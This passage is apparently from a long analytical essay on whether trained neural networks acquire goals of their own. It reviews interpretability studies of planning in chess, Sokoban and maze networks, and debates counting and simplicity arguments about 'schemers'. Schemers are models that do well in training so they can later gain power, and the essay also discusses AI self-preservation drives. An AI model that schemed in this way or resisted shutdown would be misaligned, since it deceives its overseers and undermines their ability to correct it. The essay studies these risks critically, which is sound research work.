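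He concludes that the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence to a task when someone gives it one. In his example, a system trained to win games has not learned to want to play them often, or at all. In a later overview of his work, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he agrees that a system that persistently pursued unlimited goals would have reasons to acquire resources and protect itself. But he denies that high ability requires such goals, and notes that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is a limited aim.

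In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry uses Drexler's argument to distinguish two meanings of "goal": the fixed drives of evolved creatures, which come with an impulse to stay alive, and the narrow, context-dependent targets of computer systems. He says that current systems will sit idle forever if nobody asks them anything. A reader replied that AI systems now pursue goals for an hour or more at a time, that this period is growing quickly, and that long-lasting goals are likely to follow.

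Neither Drexler nor Boudry refutes the behavioural version of step 2. A chess network that steers towards checkmate whenever someone starts a game, and does nothing between games, is consistent with everything they say. Their arguments count against expecting a drive to survive, or a goal that outlasts the task. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a system without such a drive would still have a reason to stay switched on, since that would help it achieve almost any goal. But this applies only if the system's goal extends to a time when someone might switch it off, and step 2 doesn't show that it does.

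Despite his title, Drexler also concedes in a footnote that goal-directed or even self-preserving behaviour can arise in several ways, including through reinforcement learning, imitation of people, design choices and economic pressures. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on particular conditions that developers can change. Economic pressure might eventually favour systems that are good at persisting. This is close to the argument of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, that natural selection among AI systems will give them drives for self-preservation and dominance, which Boudry and Friederich examine in *The Selfish Machine?* That selection would take place between systems competing in the world, so training a network on chess would not involve it.

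### The same behaviour without a plan

A network may behave as if it has a goal without containing one. In the extreme case, it could work like a table that lists a response to everything it could encounter. Such tables exist for all chess endings with seven or fewer pieces. A program that looks up its moves in them plays these endings perfectly without considering alternatives during the game, because a computer did the searching when it built the tables. Hubinger and colleagues say that a system that learns each response separately can never be a mesa-optimiser, however well it performs.

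The agent structure problem is the question of when a system's behaviour reveals its structure. *Agent structure problem* describes it as a conjecture, not yet precise enough to prove, that a system that behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one. Altair and colleagues (2024) tried to make this more precise in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*. They provisionally describe an agent as having a model of the world, a planner that uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and a representation of values for choosing the best result. They imagine running every possible policy in a range of environments, discarding those that do badly, and asking whether the remaining ones have this structure.

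A giant lookup table would survive selection for performance, so Altair and colleagues consider two ways to exclude it. One is to limit the length of a policy's description. A table needs a row for every sequence of observations, and the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of steps. If a system could make ten observations at each step, a table for 20 steps would need 10²⁰ rows. Any policy that performed as well within a much smaller limit would have to exploit some regularity in the task. The other way is to add new environments, because a finite table will have no entries for some of them.

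Neither method guarantees that the result is an agent. Altair and colleagues give the example of mazes without loops, where always following the left-hand wall leads to the exit. This rule is short and works in new mazes of this kind, but it involves no map or plan. A varied set of tasks favours planning only if no simple rule works for all of them. Altair and colleagues have not proved a theorem, and say they would find a disproof as exciting as a proof.

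*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) similarly argues that tables are practical only in fairly simple environments. When a system that relies on a table encounters a new input or goal, it can only interpolate crudely from the existing entries. Real networks are neither pure tables nor ideal planners, and Rajcic and Søgaard note that a single system may use several algorithms to pursue the same goal.

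### A theorem about world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, comes closest to proving part of the conjecture. It considers agents that receive a goal as an input, such as "reach the kitchen, then the garden". It proves that if an agent is good enough at goals with more than one stage, its choices alone are enough to work out an approximate world model. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of how likely each action, in each state, is to lead to each possible next state.

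The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can observe them fully, and that it is possible to get from any state to any other. The probabilities must not change over time, and the agent must have at least two actions available and not choose between them at random. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ is the estimate, then

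|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075 when n is 101 and at most about 0.0075 when n is 10,001. An agent that succeeds at longer goals must make choices that reflect the world more accurately.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door 35% of the time, and the door closes again afterwards. The robot must press a red or blue button and then push the door 20 times. It meets its goal if it pressed red and the door opens at most k times, or if it pressed blue and the door opens more than k times. If k is 6, a perfect robot presses blue, because the chance of more than six openings is about 58%. If k is 7, it presses red, because the chance of at most seven is about 60%. We can infer from where the robot switches that the door opens roughly a third of the time.

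Richens and colleagues also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They recovered models with low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

The depth matters because an agent that only has to bring about a result with its next action can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove this in a second theorem by constructing an agent that is optimal whatever value a given probability takes. An agent that acts only for immediate results therefore need not learn a world model.

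The main theorem also doesn't cover agents with a single goal, such as a chess network that only tries to win, because the proof compares what the agent does under different goals. A well-chosen set of n goals is enough. The theorem doesn't apply to a single game of chess either, because captured pieces never return and so most positions can't be reached again.

Even where the theorem applies, it supports only one part of the structure that Altair and colleagues describe. It shows that a policy encodes a world model, but Richens and colleagues state that it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. A huge table with the right entries for every goal would also satisfy the theorem, because the proof depends only on the agent's choices. And since the goals come from outside, the theorem doesn't show whether the agent has a goal of its own.

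A later extension of the theorem shows especially clearly how having a world model differs from pursuing a goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. It also shows that, for agents that don't act at random, bets between just two sequences of events are enough. In the robot example, a robot that couldn't see the door could still do as well as possible. Once it had chosen the right button, it could move at random, because the goal has no deadline and it would eventually push the door 20 times. The choice of button would reveal a world model, but few people would describe the rest of its behaviour as planning. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents also had to act quickly.

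### Which tasks favour goals

The behavioural version of step 2 is most plausible for tasks that take many steps and present obstacles nobody could have prepared for. Labelling photographs is at the other extreme, because the task ends once the network gives one answer. The network has nothing to steer and no setback to recover from, so labelling photographs extremely well is no reason to attribute a goal to it.

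For a network to develop internal search, new situations must be common, storing responses to them must be impractical, and simple rules must work much less well than search. The network also needs enough computing power or memory to search while it is running, and gradient descent has to be able to find the search procedure. Training a network to pursue many different goals would strengthen the case that it has a world model, which is useful for planning, but would not by itself show that it plans.

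Chess meets some of these conditions. A game lasts for dozens of moves against an opponent who is trying to prevent a win, so we should expect a strong chess network to pursue checkmate in the behavioural sense. No table could cover all the positions, so training favours something more compact. But the rules and the goal never change, and patterns learned in one position help in many others, so a large set of good habits might be enough without search. Results alone can't show whether a particular chess network searches, so we would have to examine its weights.

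## Has planning towards a goal been found inside narrowly trained networks?

Researchers have found planning inside networks that learned only chess or only the puzzle game Sokoban. These networks compute some of their own future moves before making the next one, and altering those computations changes the moves they make. A third network, which learned to run mazes, internally represents the location of its target, and researchers could partly redirect it by changing the represented location. Nobody has found a goal in any of the three networks that is separate from the game it learned.

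### How to look inside a network

When a network processes an input, each layer turns one set of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with the input, unlike the weights. So if a chess network considers its later moves in a position, the activations for that position should contain information about those moves.

A probe is a small model trained to predict some fact from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, has a list of weights w_k for each possible answer k. It computes the score w_k · g from the activations g and picks the answer with the highest score. A successful probe can mislead if it computes the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations. To test for this, researchers train similar probes on the raw input, or on a network with random weights, and check that these do worse. A probe can also mislead if the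 information is present but has no effect on what the network does.

Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a network's output. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. If it does, the output depended on something in those activations. Researchers can also set activations to zero, which is called ablation, or replace them with chosen values. To check whether any disturbance would have had as large an effect, they can make the same change elsewhere in the network.

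The reasoning a language model writes out may not show how it chooses its actions. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe that wrote explicit plans to force a win and chose optimal moves, but described the board wrongly. On a board with one O and six empty squares, it wrote that there were two Os and one empty square. Its good moves seem to have come from features of the prompt, not from a search that started from the actual position.

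### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that, like AlphaZero, combines a neural network with a hand-written search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network chooses a move after a single pass through its 15 layers, and still reached a rating of over 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It was trained to match the results of searches that used an earlier network. Training therefore favoured reproducing what looking ahead would find, but nobody built look-ahead into the network.

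The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for each one. (*Chessformer* (2026) reports that this design added over 100 points to the full engine's rating.) Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker version did not, because simple rules of thumb might be enough to solve the others. In one of the puzzles they kept, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice of the knight move should depend on activations at h4, although no piece goes there until the third move.

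To test this, they made a small change to each position, such as removing a piece, chosen to strongly affect this network's choice of move but hardly affect the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the destination of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct move, log(p / (1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the first move's destination and the changed square, which matter for obvious reasons, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by 0.55 on average.

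They also found that one attention head, a part of the network that passes information between squares, often passed information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Setting this connection, one of about 1.5 million like it, to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 connections together had much less effect. A probe also identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

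This is good evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play in hard tactical positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they would call search. Cruz (2025) investigated this in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, using 609 puzzles in which the network split its probability mainly between two first moves. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the odds of the other line's first move, as would be expected if the network compares the two lines by what happens later.

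Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and weaker traces of the seventh. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified responded to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred in moves one to three or in moves three to five, so the network seems to reuse a general mechanism. But Cruz admits the results cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A large stock of tactical patterns, each covering a few moves, might produce much of the same evidence.

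### Plans in Sokoban

The evidence for search is stronger in Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, DeepMind researchers used a model-free method to train a network on this game. The network has a memory and runs its three layers three times before every move. It solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before starting, and they concluded that it was planning. That evidence was behavioural, and later researchers trained similar networks to look inside them.

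Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained a probe to predict whether a box would later leave each square, and in which direction. The probe received only the network's activations for that square, yet it did far better than probes given the puzzle itself. Drawn as arrows on the grid, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and they became more accurate while the network waited.

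Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They designed 200 levels in which a box could reach its target by a short route, which the network normally took, or a long one. A probe's weights for an answer also show how to make the activations express that answer, so the edit was simply

g → g + w_k

The researchers added the probe weights for "no box leaves here" along the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. With this edit in the last layer, the network solved the level by the long route 81% of the time. Equally large edits taken from random probes succeeded 4% of the time, so disturbing the network was not enough to make it switch routes. A similar edit to the player's path worked 99% of the time, compared with 28% for random edits.

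In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found plans like these in standard difficult levels too. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. They also noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and making it wait for six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles. The network seems to have learned to give up a little reward for more time to compute, which is a very modest kind of instrumental behaviour that only helps it solve the puzzle.

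At that stage Taufeeque and colleagues thought, with low confidence, that the network did not search, partly because they could find nothing that represented a plan's value. A year later many of the same researchers worked out much of the algorithm from the weights, and reached a different view. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, describe it roughly as follows:

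1. The network marks the beginnings of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends each route one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target.
3. If a route runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last part, so that an alternative can develop.
4. If two routes send a box in different directions from the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives.

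The third step is a form of backtracking. When the researchers reversed the sign of the signal at a wall, the network planned a route straight through the wall. In the fourth step, the network chooses between routes. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this choice, both routes stayed active.

The network stores its routes in 59 of its 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations covering the whole board. Erasing the activations those channels carried over from the previous step reduced the number of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. The larger number of route channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of them still caused a 41% drop. The main mechanisms also appeared in four networks trained from other random starting points. By strengthening the weights that extend routes, the researchers got a network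 trained on 10 × 10 grids to solve a 40 × 40 level, which a network that had only memorised responses could hardly do.

So the kind of internal search that Hubinger and colleagues predicted in 2019 arises in a narrow task without anyone programming it. The conditions were favourable because the network had a memory, time to compute and activations laid out like the board. Researchers are still studying how much of each it needs. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) applied similar probes to other Sokoban networks and found that one with two layers began with a less complete plan than one with four, but caught up over the following steps and solved almost as many levels. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game, but say it remains unknown whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

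### A movable target in a maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) came earlier and addressed goals more directly. It examined a network that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese was always near the top right corner in training, and when it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the corner anyway.

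About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels appeared to mark the position of the cheese. To check this, the researchers replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes and looked at the network's preferred move at the fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. The move changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mainly the position of the cheese, and a little information about the rest of the maze.

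They then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in that layer, to a high value. The network often ignored the real cheese and went to the part of the maze that the activation corresponded to. It was harder to steer to places far from the path to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the 11 channels cannot be the only ones that matter.

Mini and colleagues describe this as retargeting a goal, but the edit may have changed something more like a belief. The network would behave the same way if it still headed for cheese but now registered the cheese in a different place. Another of their results suggests this. They took the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in a maze, and subtracted it while the network was running, which often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The distinction matters here for the same reason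 as with Levine's delivery drone, where correcting the map would leave the goal unchanged. The study also doesn't show that the maze network plans. It might have learned which way to step given the position of the cheese, without evaluating any route as a whole.

### Is there a separate goal?

The Sokoban network is the strongest candidate for having an internal objective. Taufeeque and colleagues say it settles the question of whether mesa-optimisers that act in an environment exist. They argue that the activations along a route also serve as its score, because targets raise them, obstacles lower them, and the network takes the route with the higher activations. This score differs from the training reward. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, but a long route does not get a lower score than a short one. The network usually takes the shorter route only because it finishes connecting that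 one first, and the researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes.

This fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition, since the network generates options and selects among them by something it computes internally. But its objective is limited, because the same numbers represent both the route and its score, and the preference for targets comes from the weights that start routes there. The mechanism contains no separate description of a solved puzzle that the network could apply to some other problem. The network's one known departure from the reward is in how it gets boxes to targets, and it still tries to get them there.

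Leela's network does contain something that looks like a measure of success. Its developers trained it to estimate the result of the game as well as to choose a move. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) split the activations of a newer Leela network into thousands of simpler features. One of these tends to be active all over the board when the network's estimate is very favourable. If the network chose its moves by ranking them on this estimate, it would have an internal objective in the full sense.

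The network does not always seem to play the winning move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found a way to read off the move that each layer of the network would choose if it were the last. In 8,648 hard puzzles, a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move, usually a quieter and safer one. The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles, and a probe could identify the third move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy. The researchers also ran the network on the positions that would follow. In 97% of these puzzles, its own estimate of the position was higher after the winning move than after the move it had chosen.

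When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93% of the weight on average, so the training objective does not explain the network's mistakes either. They think the network had learned a preference for safe play that suits ordinary games but fails in rare positions. To test this, they steered its activations to make it less sensitive to the opponent's threats, and it then solved 72% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. Lin and colleagues describe a similar case in which the network gave a checkmate in one move a probability of only 29%, less than it gave a more cautious capture. They traced the low probability to a pawn whose defensive role the network had overestimated.

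The preference for safety resembles a proxy for winning, but it biases the network's choice of move, and there is no sign that the network plans in order to be safe. Its look-ahead does not serve a single overriding objective. Mini and colleagues found something comparable in the maze network, which went for the cheese or the corner depending partly on how far away the cheese was. They describe it as having several context-dependent goals.

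All the edits in these studies changed only how the networks played their games. They sent a box along a different route, made a chess network play more boldly, or changed where a maze-solving network headed. Researchers also haven't identified anything inside the networks that refers to the world outside the games. The chess features that Lin and colleagues list concern pieces, squares, captures, threats and the likely result, and the labelled Sokoban channels concern boxes, targets and movements.

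This evidence doesn't rule out a hidden aim beyond the game. The list of chess features is not exhaustive, 21 of the 96 Sokoban channels have no clear interpretation, and a probe can find only what someone thought to look for. But such an aim would have to concern something that never appeared in the network's input.

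## Does good performance in training settle which goal a network has?

According to step 3 of the argument from optimisation pressure, a network's goal only has to agree with the training objective in situations that occur in training. Step 4 is the conclusion that the goal may differ from the objective or be broader than it. This reasoning is easiest to check on a task small enough to write out in full.

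### Sixteen rules for one training set

Suppose a network receives three yes-or-no features and answers yes or no. There are 2³ = 8 possible inputs. The trainers want the network to copy feature one, but features one and two match in every training example, so training covers only four of the eight inputs.

A rule for this task gives an answer to each of the eight inputs. Training fixes the answers to the four that occur and leaves the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit the training data perfectly. Twelve of them depend on feature three in some way, such as "copy feature one if feature three is yes, and otherwise copy feature two". The remaining four ignore feature three:

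| Features one and two | Occurs in training | Copy one | Copy two | Yes if both | Yes if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes | ✓ | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| no, no | ✓ | no | no | no | no |
| yes, no | | yes | no | no | yes |
| no, yes | | no | yes | no | yes |

The rules "copy feature one" and "copy feature two" give different answers on every unseen input. Further training on the same four inputs cannot separate them, because both rules get all four right. A network that had learned to copy feature two would make no errors in training but would get half of all possible inputs wrong.

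Adding new kinds of example would rule out more rules. An example with yes for feature one, no for feature two and the correct answer yes would rule out "copy two" and "yes if both". An example with no for feature one, yes for feature two and the correct answer no would then rule out "yes if either". "Copy one" would be the only remaining rule that ignores feature three, although four of the original 16 rules would still fit. Whether two new examples are enough depends on whether the network tends to ignore irrelevant features.

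That tendency is part of its inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training method to find some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. Trivial choices can affect it. The simplest network for this task gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and answers yes if the total is positive. Suppose engineers code yes and no as +2 and −2 for feature one but as +1 and −1 for feature two, and start all the weights at zero. Each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so feature one's weight grows twice as fast. When the two features disagree, feature one contributes four times as much to the total and decides the answer. If the engineers had used the larger numbers for feature two instead, the same examples would have produced a network in which feature two decides.

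So step 3 is correct as a point of logic. Carlsmith's gold coin example has the same structure, with "is a coin" and "is round and gold" as the two features that always match.

### Falling short of the stated objective

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, make a more general case against assuming that a trained model does what its objective specifies. They call this belief the Objective Satisfaction Assumption. Let L be a model's average loss over all the situations it will meet in use, f* the best possible model and f̂ the one that training actually produces. Then

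L(f̂) − L(f*) = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best model. Estimation error arises because developers train on a limited sample of situations. Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm stops before it finds the weights that do best on that sample. Maier and colleagues argue that none of the three is exactly zero in practice, however well the developers specify the objective.

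In the three-feature task, a network could have no approximation or optimisation error and still get half of the inputs wrong because of estimation error. Maier and colleagues also consider estimation error the most consequential of these errors, because a limited sample changes what training is optimising. They give the example of an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and could fail on insects photographed elsewhere. Deep learning's bias towards simple solutions can encourage such shortcuts, so it does not always favour what the developers wanted.

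However, a network's errors don't necessarily come from pursuing a different goal. A small chess network that overlooks a checkmate may just lack skill. The decomposition by Maier and colleagues shows that a trained network will not satisfy its objective perfectly, but not that it coherently pursues something else. They go on to argue that developers must limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI, but this argument depends on further claims about what capable agents would do.

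### Counting the possible goals

Some writers infer from this that a network will probably acquire a goal nobody intended. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* cites the many ways to perform well in training as a reason an AI would steer towards something other than what its makers trained it to steer towards.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith sets out a version of this idea called the counting argument. It concerns schemers, models that do well in training so that they can later gain power to pursue a goal that extends beyond the episode. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, such as collecting coins, collecting something that nearly always accompanies them, or getting the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, such as making as many paperclips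 or staples as possible, since either would give it a reason to collect coins for now. On this argument, there are therefore more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument. He does not rely on it, because training may be more likely to select some high-scoring models than others. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. If Bob's town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, that is some reason to guess Chinese, but the ratio matters much less if Bob prefers Mexican food. Similarly, factories build cars even though almost every arrangement of car parts fails to make one.

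Selection during training can also quickly overcome a large numerical advantage for scheming goals. Carlsmith imagines 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for each non-scheming goal, and supposes that each step of gradient descent can at least halve the possibilities. A hundred extra steps would then cancel the schemers' advantage, and he thinks the largest training runs may well take more than a million steps. But this works only if something makes training favour the non-scheming goals. In the three-feature task, extra steps on the same inputs would never eliminate "copy feature two". Carlsmith suggests that schemers may be at a disadvantage because they have to do extra reasoning about when to cooperate and when to stop.

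Carlsmith is instead persuaded by what he calls the hazy counting argument. A model could become a schemer in many ways, so unless there is a good reason to think training will avoid them, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that the argument is informal and would like a more principled version.

### Why networks don't just memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024) argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit, that is, memorise their training examples and fail on new ones. A network that generalises has to give fairly specific answers to unseen inputs, while one that overfits can answer them in almost any way. There are more ways to overfit, so by the counting argument we should expect overfitting.

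Their example is a network that learned to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums. The number of rules that fit all 992 training problems is 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008, which has over 430 million digits. The proportion of these rules that get more than half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to calculate. Yet networks trained on this problem do generalise to new sums. By the same count, larger networks should generalise worse because they can represent more of the rules that fail on new problems, but wider networks usually generalise better.

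This isn't because networks can't learn the bad rules. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to do well on their training examples and badly on others. In one case the classifiers were almost perfect on the training data but scored under 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Their weights were close to those of a normally trained network, which scored 98.5%.

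Carlsmith answers that reasoning under ignorance will sometimes give a high probability to something false. Suppose Bob's town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that he spent an afternoon playing golf. We would have wrongly guessed that he went to a cinema, but we could still reasonably guess that he had dinner at one of the town's thousand Chinese restaurants. To use the evidence about overfitting against scheming, Belrose and Pope would need to find a property that training favours and schemers lack. Consistent behaviour on old and new inputs is not enough, because a schemer is also consistent in the sense that it pursues the same goal throughout and changes only its tactics.

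### Counting rules and counting weights

Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and others who commented on the essay think the overfitting argument is wrong to count rules, because training selects weights, and many settings of the weights can produce the same rule. The mathematician Daniel Murfet explains in AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) that there are always ways to vary a neural network's weights without changing what it does. A simple rule tends to leave more of the weights free to vary, so more settings implement it.

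A toy calculation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose a network's weights amount to 20 bits. A rule that uses 5 of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 settings implement it. A rule that uses 12 leaves 8 free, so only 256 settings implement it. Suppose also that, of the 16 rules, the four that ignore feature three use 5 bits each and the other twelve use 12 each. If we pick a setting at random from those that fit the training data, it will implement one of the four simple rules about 98% of the time.

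Yet it will implement "copy feature one" only about 24% of the time, no more often than "copy feature two". A preference for simple rules can therefore explain why networks generalise without determining which of several simple rules they will learn. Belrose and Pope's evidence mostly concerns whether networks generalise at all, whereas step 3 requires only that two or three simple rules fit the training data equally well.

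The evidence is still somewhat reassuring, because networks often learn the rule that people intended. One commenter pointed out that language models can follow instructions in other languages even when developers trained them to do so only in English. If networks learned unintended rules as often as a simple count of possible rules suggests, image classifiers and speech synthesisers should not work.

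### What equal ignorance implies

Belrose and Pope trace the counting argument's mistake to the principle of indifference, under which we give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. But the probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If all 16 rules are equally likely, "copy feature one" has a probability of 1/16. But we could first ask whether the network uses feature three, give each answer a probability of one half, and then divide each half equally among its rules. The probability of "copy feature one" is then 1/8, although we know no more than before.

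*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Suppose a triangle with equal sides sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and we want the probability that a random chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. There is no correct answer until we specify how to choose the chord, and the essay argues that the same applies to a "random" goal.

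A commenter objected that goals that are good for humans would be rare under almost any sensible way of dividing up the possible goals. The essay's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs, but a selection process can easily make legs common. We learn little from how rare a kind of goal is among the possibilities without knowing how strongly training selects for it. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, though less the further the count is from how developers really train systems.

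Carlsmith agrees that the principle of indifference has serious problems, but thinks its critics should offer some replacement. If one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, it seems reasonable to give any particular resident a low probability of guilt. Critics who reject counting altogether should explain why it seems to work in this case.

### Simplicity arguments

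A simplicity argument relies on a claim about inductive bias rather than on the principle of indifference. If training favours simple goals, schemers may have an advantage, because almost any long-term goal can motivate scheming and training can settle on whichever is simplest. Other models need a goal closely tied to the reward, and that goal may be more complex.

Carlsmith thinks this advantage is probably tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts about as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, which is a millionth of the model. A schemer would not save even this much, because it needs the same concepts to work out what training rewards. It could only save parameters that specify which concept it aims at. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to specify any of them, so the saving might be about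 50 parameters. Carlsmith also notes that a very strong preference for simple goals would have odd consequences. For example, a model trained to collect coins might end up maximising hydrogen because that was a simpler goal.

For a narrow network, simplicity seems to count against goals outside the task. A large language model already has a concept of hydrogen, so a goal involving hydrogen might require little extra machinery. A chess network would have to build the concept from scratch, with no help from its input, using weights that could otherwise improve its play. But a proxy within the task may be simpler than the intended goal. For instance, counting captured pieces is easier than judging who will win.

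Belrose and Pope argue that "simplicity" is too ambiguous to support predictions, and that what people know about inductive bias is evidence against scheming. Networks tend to favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They also construct a parallel argument for overfitting, since memorising the training data and giving the same answer to everything else sounds simple. Carlsmith finds this parallel unconvincing because fitting the training data and then switching to a completely different function is not simple overall.

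Researchers have begun to measure the complexity of trained networks instead of relying on intuition. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a measure from singular learning theory, the mathematics that Murfet describes. In experiments on the Pythia family of language models, the measure closely tracked how far the researchers could compress a model. But it applies to a whole network, and nobody can yet use it to compare the complexity of two goals that the network might have had.

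### Is there a goal to count?

Belrose and Pope's other main objection is that counting goals may make no sense. Goal realism is the view that a network has a definite internal goal that explains its behaviour, almost as if that goal could be swapped for another. They instead favour goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits that are triggered in different contexts, and that a "goal" is just a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour.

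The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested that the principle of indifference applies only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the outcome. If goals explain behaviour, one might apply the principle to goals but not to behaviour, and so defend the counting argument about scheming without accepting the one about overfitting. This defence fails if behaviour is more fundamental than goals.

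Belrose and Pope give several reasons to doubt that networks have goal slots. Engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling it from separate reusable parts, and a network specialised for one goal need not be able to pursue others. Even an explicit internal score may not work like a goal. They imagine a hospital system that uses a language model to generate many surgical plans and picks the one that a classifier rates as least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The more plans the system considers, the more it will find that exploit the classifier's flaws, such as a plan in which staff constantly clean the operating theatre and never operate. They see no reason to expect the system to start blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

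The networks researchers have examined give this view some support, because neither the Sokoban network nor Leela's network looks like a general planner whose goal could be replaced. The maze network looks more like one, but the edits that redirected it may have changed a belief rather than a goal.

Carlsmith replies that explicit goals do help explain what people do. Someone who buys a flight because they want to go to New York represents that goal and how the flight will achieve it. He thinks that if AI systems plan like this, they have goals in a fairly strong sense. Belrose later said that her and Pope's attack on goal realism was only a fallback for readers who still accepted some form of indifference, and that they had not meant to deny that people could accurately describe some AI systems as having goals.

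Goal reductionism doesn't remove the problem that step 3 raises. Belrose and Pope discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. They argue that if flies and dots always appear together, the question need not have a precise answer, and evolution only has to produce a frog that behaves correctly in the situations it is likely to encounter. But "copy feature one" and "copy feature two" give different outputs on half of all inputs, whether or not we call either of them a goal. This difference matters when the network is given inputs that did not occur in training. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that it is an open question which of a system's learned patterns will dominate in such situations.

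### Goals compatible with training

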